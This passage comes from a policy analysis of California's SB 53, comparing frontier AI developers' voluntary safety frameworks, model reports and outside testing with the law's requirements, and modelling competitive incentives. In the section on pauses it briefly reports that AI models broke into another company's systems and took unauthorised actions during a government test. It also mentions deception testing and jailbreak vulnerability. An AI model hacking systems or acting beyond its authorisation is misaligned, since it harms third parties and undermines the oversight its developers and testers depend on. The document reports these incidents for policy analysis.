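The share is above half in every row, so publishing a framework was common practice by the end of 2025. But the last row weakens the argument about laggards, because all seven large American developers had already published one. None of the eight companies without a framework appears in Epoch AI's estimate of who had trained a model above California's threshold, though that estimate is incomplete. On this measure, SB 53 could stop companies from withdrawing their frameworks, but there were few companies it could compel to start publishing one.

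In February 2025, when the Seoul promises fell due, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. This is a press release from a campaigning group, and its test is strict, because a company that keeps most of the parts still fails. It doesn't contradict METR's more favourable count, since a company can publish a framework that leaves out part of what it promised.

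### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks on nine elements. All twelve contain three of them: safeguards on release, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. The other six are less common.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Share of all 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 | 55% |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 45% |
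| Conditions for halting release | 9 | 45% |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 35% |

Fewer than half of the Seoul signatories published a framework with capability thresholds, although all seven of the large American developers did. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia lack such thresholds. Cohere's framework focuses mainly on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, so a researcher interested in catastrophic risk might not count it.

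Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, but its written framework contains all nine elements, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The framework of xAI, which signed the Code's safety chapter, contains six. It lacks conditions for halting development, a schedule for evaluations, and a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests.

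This comparison covers what the companies wrote, not its quality or whether they follow it. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Meta's framework a D+, the same grade as xAI's. They liked that Meta defines thresholds by outcome, but thought the thresholds for action were set at too high a level of risk, and they could not tell who had the authority to stop a release.

### Scorecards

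The *AI Safety Index* is the best-known scorecard of 2025. For the December edition, eight academics and policy specialists graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba received a D–.

These grades are poor evidence of which companies lag behind their peers, though people sometimes cite them for that. The reviewers judged companies against an absolute standard, with no fixed weights, so a company that does exactly what its peers do can still get a D. The overall grade also averages in matters that no transparency law covers, such as a company's plan for controlling superintelligence, on which no company scored above a D.

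One of the index's ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company signed the Code, and another concerns the Seoul commitments. Meta's D– in this area therefore partly reflects its refusal, and citing the grade as proof that a company that refuses commitments also behaves worse would count the refusal twice. Two other indicators give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing its statement against superintelligence, which have little to do with how a company tests its models.

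Score changes between editions need similar care. In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F, with 0.37 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. By December, DeepSeek had 1.02 points and a D, though it still had no framework. Between the two editions, the institute changed several indicators, added two reviewers, and began giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation. Those changes may account for some of the improvement.

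The same difficulty affects a larger index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Stanford HAI presented the results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). A real decline in disclosure would support Anthropic's warning that companies might cut back unless a law stopped them. But the 2025 index also made several indicators harder to satisfy, so lower scores alone do not show that any company withdrew information.

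The evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected for its reviewers is more useful than the grades, because it records what each company disclosed about its main model. Five of the eight companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) described tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks. All of these except Meta described tests for deception or similar misbehaviour. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had tested whether the model could carry out AI research by itself, and only they explained how they tried to bring out its full capabilities.

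None of the eight companies had commissioned independent experts to check its safety evaluations. None reported a controlled trial of whether people with access to the model in question do better at a dangerous task than people without it.

Small changes in the question again have a large effect on the result. Five of the eight companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their systems. However, OpenAI, Google and xAI exclude attempts to make the model misbehave from their main programmes, and Meta limits its programme to privacy and security. Only Anthropic's programme pays for methods of getting past a model's safeguards. So 63% of the companies have a bug bounty, but only 13% have an ongoing bounty for unsafe model behaviour.

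"Outside testing" covers an equally wide range of practices. OpenAI named nine outside groups that tested GPT-5, including the American and British government institutes, and gave some of them a version without the usual safeguards. Google DeepMind paid its testers and did not name them. xAI told the institute that outsiders had access to Grok 4 for more than five weeks, but it did not name them either. Z.ai has no published framework, but it was the only one of the eight companies to let testers publish their results without its approval once the model was released.

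### Late, thin and missing reports

A company can publish reports on its models and still leave the public uninformed if the reports come late or omit the important tests. Some companies that had signed the White House or Seoul commitments did this in 2025.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. The model card that the Future of Life Institute consulted bears the date 20 August, about six weeks later. Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March, describing it as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.

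Google's label and OpenAI's explanation both affect the count. A company that decides which of its releases are experimental and which of its models fall short of the frontier can truthfully claim to publish a report with every major model, even while people use other models without reports. A researcher has to define "major" and "release" before looking at any company's record. One workable rule is to include every publicly available model that the company describes as its most capable in some respect, and to treat the first day of public access as the release date.

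In its report on Llama 4, Meta stated that experts had designed tests of whether the model could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, but it did not disclose the tests' scope or methods. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the tests were any good, and they must rely on Meta's account of the result.

The Future of Life Institute found no report of tests for dangerous capabilities for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed neither those nor the White House commitments, so they did not break those promises. But according to Zhang and colleagues, both signed a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024 to assess safety before making a model public. The same paper cites a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk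 evaluations.

### The leading developers at the end of 2025

The table below covers the eight companies in the December index. Its evidence on models and whistleblowing stops at 8 November 2025, so it could miss a document published later that year. "Survey only" means the company described the practice to the Future of Life Institute but had not published it.

| Developer | Framework published | Report with each major model | Outside testing before release | Incident reporting | Whistleblower channel |
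|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Detailed for GPT-5; none for GPT-4.1 | Yes, testers named | Promised through the Code | Public policy |
| Anthropic | Yes | Detailed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, testers named | Promised through the Code | Internal policy; public version promised |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Detailed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but late | Yes, testers not named | Promised through the Code | Survey only |
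| xAI | Yes | Short for Grok 4, and late | Survey only, testers not named | Promised through the Code | Survey only |
| Meta | Yes | Thin for Llama 4 | No mention found | No voluntary promise found | Reporting line in code of conduct; no public policy |
| Z.ai | No | No dangerous-capability tests reported for GLM-4.6 | Survey only | Required by Chinese law | None found |
| DeepSeek | No | No dangerous-capability tests reported for R1 | No mention found | Required by Chinese law | None found |
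| Alibaba | No | No dangerous-capability tests reported for Qwen3-Max | No mention found | Required by Chinese law | Channels in code of ethics; no public policy |

With so few companies, a single one can change the share that follows a practice by 13 percentage points or more. It is therefore safer to call a practice common only if more than half of the companies follow it under every reasonable choice of which companies to include and what evidence to accept.

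Publishing a framework easily counts as common practice. So does publishing some account of dangerous-capability testing for the company's main model, which five of the eight companies had done, including all five American ones. But only four of the eight gave any methods or results for tests related to biological weapons, one short of a majority. Promptly publishing a report with every major model was not common practice even among the American companies, since OpenAI, Google and xAI each failed to do so at least once in 2025.

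Outside testing is a borderline case. Three of the five American companies had publicly documented it, or four if xAI's survey reply counts. Adding Microsoft and Amazon would lower the publicly documented share to three of seven, because Wang and colleagues found no evidence of external testing from either. But that finding is a year older, and either company may have started since.

Companies commonly promised to report incidents, but nobody can show that they commonly did so. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter promise to report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, so Meta did not avoid that duty by refusing to sign the Code. Anthropic had separately promised to notify the American government about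 models that need stronger security, and Google DeepMind had promised to share information with authorities when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Those promises concern what a model can do, so a company could keep them without ever reporting an incident.

Only OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy, so having one was not common practice. Six of the eight companies had some kind of internal channel, but an employee of xAI or Google DeepMind would have had no public policy to cite if the company failed to honour it.

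On these five practices, Meta lagged behind its American peers mainly in outside testing and in the detail of its model report. The gap in testing is uncertain. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with outside testing at the end of 2024, so Meta may have stopped since then, or it may have had outsiders test Llama 4 and not mentioned it. xAI gets credit for outside testing because it answered a survey that Meta ignored.

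## Deciding whether the holdouts should be bound by law

Showing that a company does less than its peers is not enough to justify compelling it to do more. Meta's report on Llama 4 gave little detail about its most important tests, but a legislature could have left the matter to Meta's customers. Supporters of laws that make common practice compulsory must also argue that competition keeps companies from voluntarily doing what would be better for all of them. They usually make this argument by calling for a level playing field. It rests on assumptions about incentives that a small example makes easier to see.

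### Two companies and one safety practice

Suppose two companies each earn 10 units. A safety practice costs the company that adopts it 1 unit. It also lowers a risk the two companies share, since a serious accident at either would anger the public and perhaps lead to restrictions on both. That reduction is worth 1 unit to each company, whichever adopted the practice. A company that skips the practice while its rival follows it takes 2 units from the rival, for instance by launching earlier and winning customers.

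If both comply, each pays 1, gains 1 from its own practice and 1 from its rival's, and ends with 11. If both skip, each keeps 10. If only one complies, it ends with 10 − 1 + 1 − 2 = 8, and the other ends with 10 + 1 + 2 = 13.

| A company's result | Rival complies | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 11 | 8 |
| It skips | 13 | 10 |

In either column, skipping is worth 2 more than complying, so each company skips, and both end with 10 when they could have had 11 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies that would like to slow down but fear doing so alone.

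An expected penalty above 2 reverses the result. A company that skips then ends with less than 11 if its rival complies and less than 8 if its rival skips, so complying is better in both cases. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 8. A fine of $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, would hardly matter to a large developer if skipping a test gave it a lead of several weeks, unless bad publicity also hurt the company.

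Whether the trap exists depends on the cost of the practice (*c*), the benefit that each company gets when one of them adopts it (*b*), and the business that a skipping company takes from a complying one (*t*). A company gains *c* + *t* − *b* by skipping, whatever its rival does. Both companies prefer universal compliance to universal skipping if 2*b* is greater than *c*. The trap therefore exists only if *b* is between *c*/2 and *c* + *t*, which in this example means between 0.5 and 3. If *b* is lower, the practice is not worth its cost to the companies even if both adopt it, and if *b* is higher, each would adopt it without any law.

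In this example, the temptation to skip the practice comes entirely from *t*. If customers did not move, the practice would cost a company exactly as much as the company gained from it, so skipping it would bring no advantage. If customers preferred the more careful company, *t* would be negative and no penalty would be needed. Anyone who applies the argument to a particular practice should therefore be able to say what business a company wins by skipping it.

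The example also assumes that the companies choose only once. Real companies choose again with each new model, and each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose that a company complies until its rival skips, and then skips forever. By skipping, the rival gains 2 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. It does better to keep complying if it values each round at more than two-thirds of the one before. This kind of cooperation needs no fine, but each company must be able to see whether the other complied, so compulsory disclosure could help even without heavy penalties. Cooperation would fail if one company expected to gain a decisive lead, because later rounds would then matter little.

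A law must also cover both companies. If it binds only one, that company gets 8 and its rival gets 13, whereas each would get 10 with no law. American developers and policymakers make this argument about China, whose open-weight models are catching up, as Axios notes.

Finally, the example leaves out everyone except the companies. If an accident would mostly harm other people, a law could be justified even where *b* is below 0.5. That is the usual argument for protecting third parties, and it doesn't depend on a level playing field.

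### Voluntary programmes in other industries

If the example is roughly right, a voluntary programme without penalties should attract companies that sign and then do little. One test is the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started it in October 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal had damaged every chemical company's reputation. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but let each company set its own pollution targets. Companies assessed themselves every year, no outsider had to check the results, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

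In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies and came from reports that federal law required of factories handling large amounts of toxic chemicals. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

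Larger companies, those with well-known names and those with higher emissions than expected were more likely to be members when the programme began. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 points a year, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.4 for annual changes. It was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test could measure the effect of membership only in the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

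The programme looks less favourable when the years before and after it began are compared. From 1990, non-members cut their toxic emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points. This gap remained significant under the stricter test.

These models explain only a few per cent of the variation between companies, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. Emissions across the industry also fell by nearly half, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Their study is good evidence that Responsible Care attracted poor performers and did not make its members improve faster, but weaker evidence that membership made them worse.

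King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute oversaw fewer companies, regulation had already reduced competition between them, and a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed it. The institute twice sent its own assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often on third-party checks.

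The threat of a law can also lead companies to act voluntarily. The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, whose work King and Lenox cite, mainly study this effect. In their account, companies may improve just enough that campaigners no longer think a law is worth fighting for. Both sides can gain, because the public gets some improvement without a political fight. But the companies aim only to satisfy their critics, which may require much less than the harm warrants. The improvement also lasts only as long as the threat is credible. A high rate of voluntary practice just before a law passes therefore cannot show what companies would have done if nobody had proposed one.

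Some companies don't adopt a practice even when it would be profitable. After working with an environmental group, the chemical company Dow cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year, according to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. The group then approached 65 other firms about similar projects, and none accepted. Competition cannot easily explain those refusals, since Dow's project apparently saved money. Where inattention is the cause, a law may work by forcing managers to look at the problem, even if the penalty is small.

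Several of these findings apply to AI. Safety frameworks resemble the Responsible Care codes in that each company sets its own thresholds, usually with no independent check on whether it keeps to them. The chemical study also gives reason not to treat a signature as evidence of good conduct, since a company with a poor record may have the most to gain from signing.

Frontier developers are closer in number to nuclear operators than to the 1,500 chemical companies, so they can watch each other more easily. But they compete fiercely, and no equivalent of the nuclear regulator oversees most of their safety measures. AI also doesn't have anything like the compulsory emissions reports that made King and Lenox's study possible. A reporting law would give researchers more data for testing current safety practices, so even someone who doubts that those practices work has a reason to support one.

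Neither industry's experience is evidence that a law making AI practices compulsory would succeed. King and Lenox compared companies inside and outside a voluntary programme, and the law didn't require any of them to follow its codes.

### Anthropic's argument and its own conduct

Anthropic has made the level-playing-field argument more explicitly than most developers. It endorsed SB 53 with the warning described earlier, that developers might otherwise cut back on safety and disclosure (Anthropic, 2025). It repeated the point when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how it complies with the law and is dated 19 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). Anthropic wrote then that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows.

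Two months later, Anthropic dropped one of its own commitments, partly because of competition. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework first published in 2023, committed it not to train or deploy a dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if they were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed that commitment. It explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. The reasoning is the same as in the two-company example, except that the losses also include public safety.

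The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights now appears only among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if all its main competitors have strong safeguards and it does not yet match them. Both promises depend on Anthropic having good information about its rivals.

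The change was smaller than it first appears, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and, as Williams and Freund note, the old commitment already had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version allowed it to do so if a rival was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Still, the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund also viewed the change negatively at first, but came to see it more positively because they thought it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise that the company would not honour.

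This episode supports part of Anthropic's first claim, since a developer did weaken a safety commitment for competitive reasons. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was responding to competition it expected. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited tests too ambiguous to show whether a model was dangerous, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The mention of the political climate fits Lyon and Maxwell's account, in which voluntary commitments weaken as the threat of regulation recedes.

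Competition had weakened Anthropic's promise to stop, but in the same policy the company promised to publish more, with a new report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. The episode therefore does not support the claim that developers cut back on disclosure.

Anthropic retreated openly, publishing its new policy with an explanation and a list of earlier changes. SB 53 explains little of this openness, because Anthropic was already publishing revisions to its policy before the law existed. Like New York's law, SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework (Mayer Brown, 2025). That rule can stop a company from withdrawing a promise silently. But Anthropic's promise to pause was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called voluntary, and it had designated a separate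 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as its legal one. Even if the promise had been in the legal document, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a reason.

OpenAI also keeps two documents. It published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026), while its older Preparedness Framework continues to cover practices that go beyond the law. A company may separate the two so that it can set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing one. It may also prefer to keep its most demanding promises where no regulator can enforce them. The compliance document is the place to start when checking what a developer is legally bound to do, even though the voluntary policy is usually better known.

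### When companies pause anyway

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed some of their own work in 2026 without a legal duty to do so, which suggests that skipping a safety measure is not always in a developer's interest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

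Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that no incident prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic delayed its work at least twice in the year it gave up its promise to pause.

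These cases are evidence against the simplest version of the example. An incident increases a company's own gain from being careful, and if *b* becomes large enough, the dilemma disappears. Reputation may also matter, since Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. But the pauses were short, and the companies chose when to end them. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international mechanism to slow development, arguing that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone.

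The example fits some practices better than others. A company that delays a model can lose customers to rivals. Publishing a safety framework costs little and loses a company few customers, and all seven large American developers had published one by the end of 2025. The level-playing-field argument is therefore weakest for publishing a framework, the practice SB 53 most clearly codifies, and strongest for delaying a model, which SB 53 leaves voluntary. Outside testing and prompt reports fall in between, because they can hold up a launch.

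### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its requirements for a type of dangerous capability if a rival releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

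The clause resembles the strategy of complying until a rival skips, but it limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response. If two companies followed such a rule, neither could drop below the other, so they would not push each other to weaken their safeguards. A company without such a rule could still lead both to weaken theirs, because they would only have to stay more protective than that company.

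This strengthens the argument for binding a laggard. A single developer with weak safeguards can affect the conduct of companies that keep their word, and counting how many companies follow a practice would not reveal that risk in advance. But a law would remove the risk only if it required the safeguards themselves. If it only required the laggard to publish a framework, the laggard could comply by accurately describing weak safeguards, and OpenAI could more easily confirm that the condition for lowering its own safeguards had been met.

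### Leading companies and their rivals' costs

A company that already follows a practice gains when a law forces its rivals to follow it too. In the example, if one company complies and the other doesn't, a law moves them from 8 and 13 to 11 each, so the complying company gains 3 and the other loses 2. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company seeks a rule because of the burden it places on competitors.

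The complying company would favour the law even if the practice were useless. Suppose *b* is 0, so the practice does not reduce risk. Before the law, the complying company has 7 and the skipping company has 12. Afterwards, both have 9. The complying company gains 2, although the two together lose 1 and nobody is safer. Anthropic's support for SB 53, or OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois law, is therefore poor evidence that the requirements reduce risk.

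Costs may also differ between companies. If the practice cost the leader 1 and its smaller rival 4, a law that bound both would leave the leader with 11 and the rival with 8, whereas each would have 10 if neither complied. The revenue threshold in SB 53 partly addresses this problem. The law covers companies such as Meta, which can easily afford to write a framework, and exempts small competitors, so it is unlikely to keep them out of the market.

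Critics made a similar charge in July 2026 against the petition to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists among their complaints regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Industry opposition is no better a guide to a rule's merits than industry support. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 (2025) recorded that two industry groups opposed the bill and three more opposed it unless it was amended, though some might not have updated their positions after recent changes to the bill. Their opposition suggests that they expected the bill to burden someone, but it doesn't show whether the benefits outweighed the burden.

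If a law's supporters stand to profit from it, that is a reason to examine it more closely, especially any clause that the leading companies satisfy in an unusual way that rivals would find expensive to copy. The law may still be a good one.

### Practice as evidence of feasibility

When most developers follow a practice, legislators learn that companies can carry it out and still compete, but not that it prevents harm. Responsible Care's codes were common practice among the largest chemical companies, yet its members improved no faster than other companies. In the example, a law that made both companies adopt a practice with *b* below 0.5 would leave both worse off, no matter how many companies elsewhere had adopted it.

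Dangerous-capability tests illustrate the difference. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The results of a longer laboratory trial it had supported were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A law could make every developer run the quick tests without anyone learning whether a model was dangerous.

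Feasibility also depends on the company. A measure that seven large American developers can manage may be much harder for a company that releases its weights openly or has far fewer staff. Evidence from existing practice is strongest when the companies already following the measure resemble those the law would newly bind.

### Consent, and what a refuser is owed

A company that adopts a practice voluntarily keeps the right to stop. Anthropic used that right in February 2026, when it revised one of its voluntary policies, and it revised the policy three more times by the end of May. A company may agree to publish a framework because it can change the framework later if a promise proves unwise. Agreeing on those terms does not mean accepting a duty enforced by fines. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 expected regulation to replace the commitments eventually, but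 they did not agree to any particular law by signing.

Making a voluntary practice compulsory takes away a company's right to stop, which is a real loss even if the company never meant to stop. If developers expect legislators to turn every voluntary practice into a duty, they may experiment less or promise less in public. Legislators can reduce this risk by codifying practices that have become stable and leaving newer ones voluntary for a while.

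A legislature does not need a company's consent to bind it. Its authority to make general rules comes from the constitution and the voters, and the federal government did not need factories to agree before it could make them report toxic emissions. The people whom a dangerous model might harm have not consented to that risk either. Requiring consent would also give a veto to the company that gains most from skipping the practice. In the example, the company with 13 would never agree to a law that left it with 11, although the other company would gain more than the first lost. Legislators can therefore cite common practice as evidence about cost, but they should not present it as agreement.

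A company that refused a voluntary commitment is still owed fair treatment under the law that follows:

- The law should apply to every company in a defined class and be enforced equally, including against companies that signed. The US Constitution forbids legislatures to punish a named party without trial.
- Legislators should answer the company's specific objections. If their case is that most developers already do what the law requires, any clause that goes further needs a separate justification.
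- The company needs clear duties, enough time to meet them, protection for genuine trade secrets and access to a court. Where another measure would reduce the risk equally well, it should be able to use that instead.
- The earlier refusal should not count as an offence or increase a later fine. It was lawful, and punishing it would in effect make the commitment compulsory without a vote.

Legislators should also be willing to reconsider the objections of companies that refused. If Meta or any other company argued that a practice was useless, and evidence gathered under the law later supports that argument, legislators should repeal the requirement for everyone.

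## Comparing SB 53 with existing practice, clause by clause

When Senator Scott Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill in July 2025, his office wrote in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill's requirements "codify voluntary agreements made by leading AI developers". Anthropic went further in its letter of support, claiming that many frontier companies, including itself, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed these practices. The letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted in its September analysis of the bill, did not name Meta or xAI. *What is California's AI safety law?*, from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, describes much of the law more cautiously, as codifying practices that major companies "already claim to follow".

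A company can promise a measure without carrying it out, or claim to carry it out without offering proof. Depending on the clause and on which companies the law covers, SB 53 may require measures that companies have only promised, measures they say they carry out, or measures they have proved they carry out.

### How many companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes affiliates' revenue in its $500 million threshold, but that threshold matters only once a company has passed the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company that has never started training a model of that size has no duties under the bill, whatever its revenue.

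Brookings wrote that no current model met the compute threshold, which it described as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. It added that about five to eight companies fell under the law, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Both statements could be true only if those companies had already begun training much larger models. By contrast, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reported that outside analysts put a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The law firm WilmerHale gave no estimate but noted in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) that few companies had publicly disclosed passing the threshold.

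Estimates of training compute show that Carnegie was right. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, a figure it rates as high-precision, and Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, seven months before Governor Newsom signed the law. Epoch's mid-2025 list also has 33 models above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold that Brookings thought remote.

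The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic at that time were less certain. In mid-2025 Epoch estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below the threshold, although CSIS cites later Epoch figures that are above it. Epoch estimated Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, but called this speculative and gave a range from half to twice the threshold.

By 2026 there was much less doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI had each trained a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 10²⁷ operations each for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud, assuming that about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, ran for three months at 40% of their maximum speed. The estimate is informal, but it would have to be ten times too high for either model to fall below the threshold. It also fits Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed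 compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected about ten models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and about thirty by the start of 2027.

The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names the five largest frontier developers by computing power as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. All five very probably meet both thresholds now. Microsoft and Amazon easily meet the revenue threshold but may or may not have trained a large enough model. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is therefore five to seven large frontier developers. Brookings' range was about right, although its statement about compute was wrong.

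On public estimates, Meta, the company best known for refusing the European Code, may not yet have been subject to SB 53 when the law passed. Its largest model on Epoch's mid-2025 list was Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Epoch estimated its compute at 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about half the threshold. Given Meta's computing capacity, the law probably covers it today, but SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders still have to infer it.

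Epoch's list has no Chinese model above 10²⁶, so on these figures the law did not cover the Chinese developers that had published no framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's latest models were outside the law's scope, although US government testers found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

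SB 53 resembles existing practice partly because legislators dropped much of what went beyond that practice in its predecessor, SB 1047. The earlier bill would have regulated conduct directly. According to the July analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training began and build in the ability to shut a model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

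Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message he objected that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he commissioned an expert group to provide it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group, which published its final report in June 2025 and summarised its approach as "trust, but verify".

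Wiener introduced SB 53 as a much smaller bill, with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state Senate passed that version 37 to 0. The transparency duties were added in July, after that vote, so the unanimous result isn't evidence that senators agreed on them. When the finished bill returned to the Senate on 13 September, it passed 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

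In July the Assembly committee proposed yearly outside audits to check whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give an industry of AI auditors time to develop. By September legislators had removed them, and the committee said that round of changes was a response to the bill's opponents.

| Provision | Versions from summer 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
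| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected by this law |
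| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Nearly all the changes made the bill less demanding. The last row is an exception, because the lower casualty threshold brings more risks within the law. Legislators also strengthened the main duty on frameworks. The 8 July version required a large developer to write, implement and publish its protocol, and the final text also requires the developer to "comply with" it.

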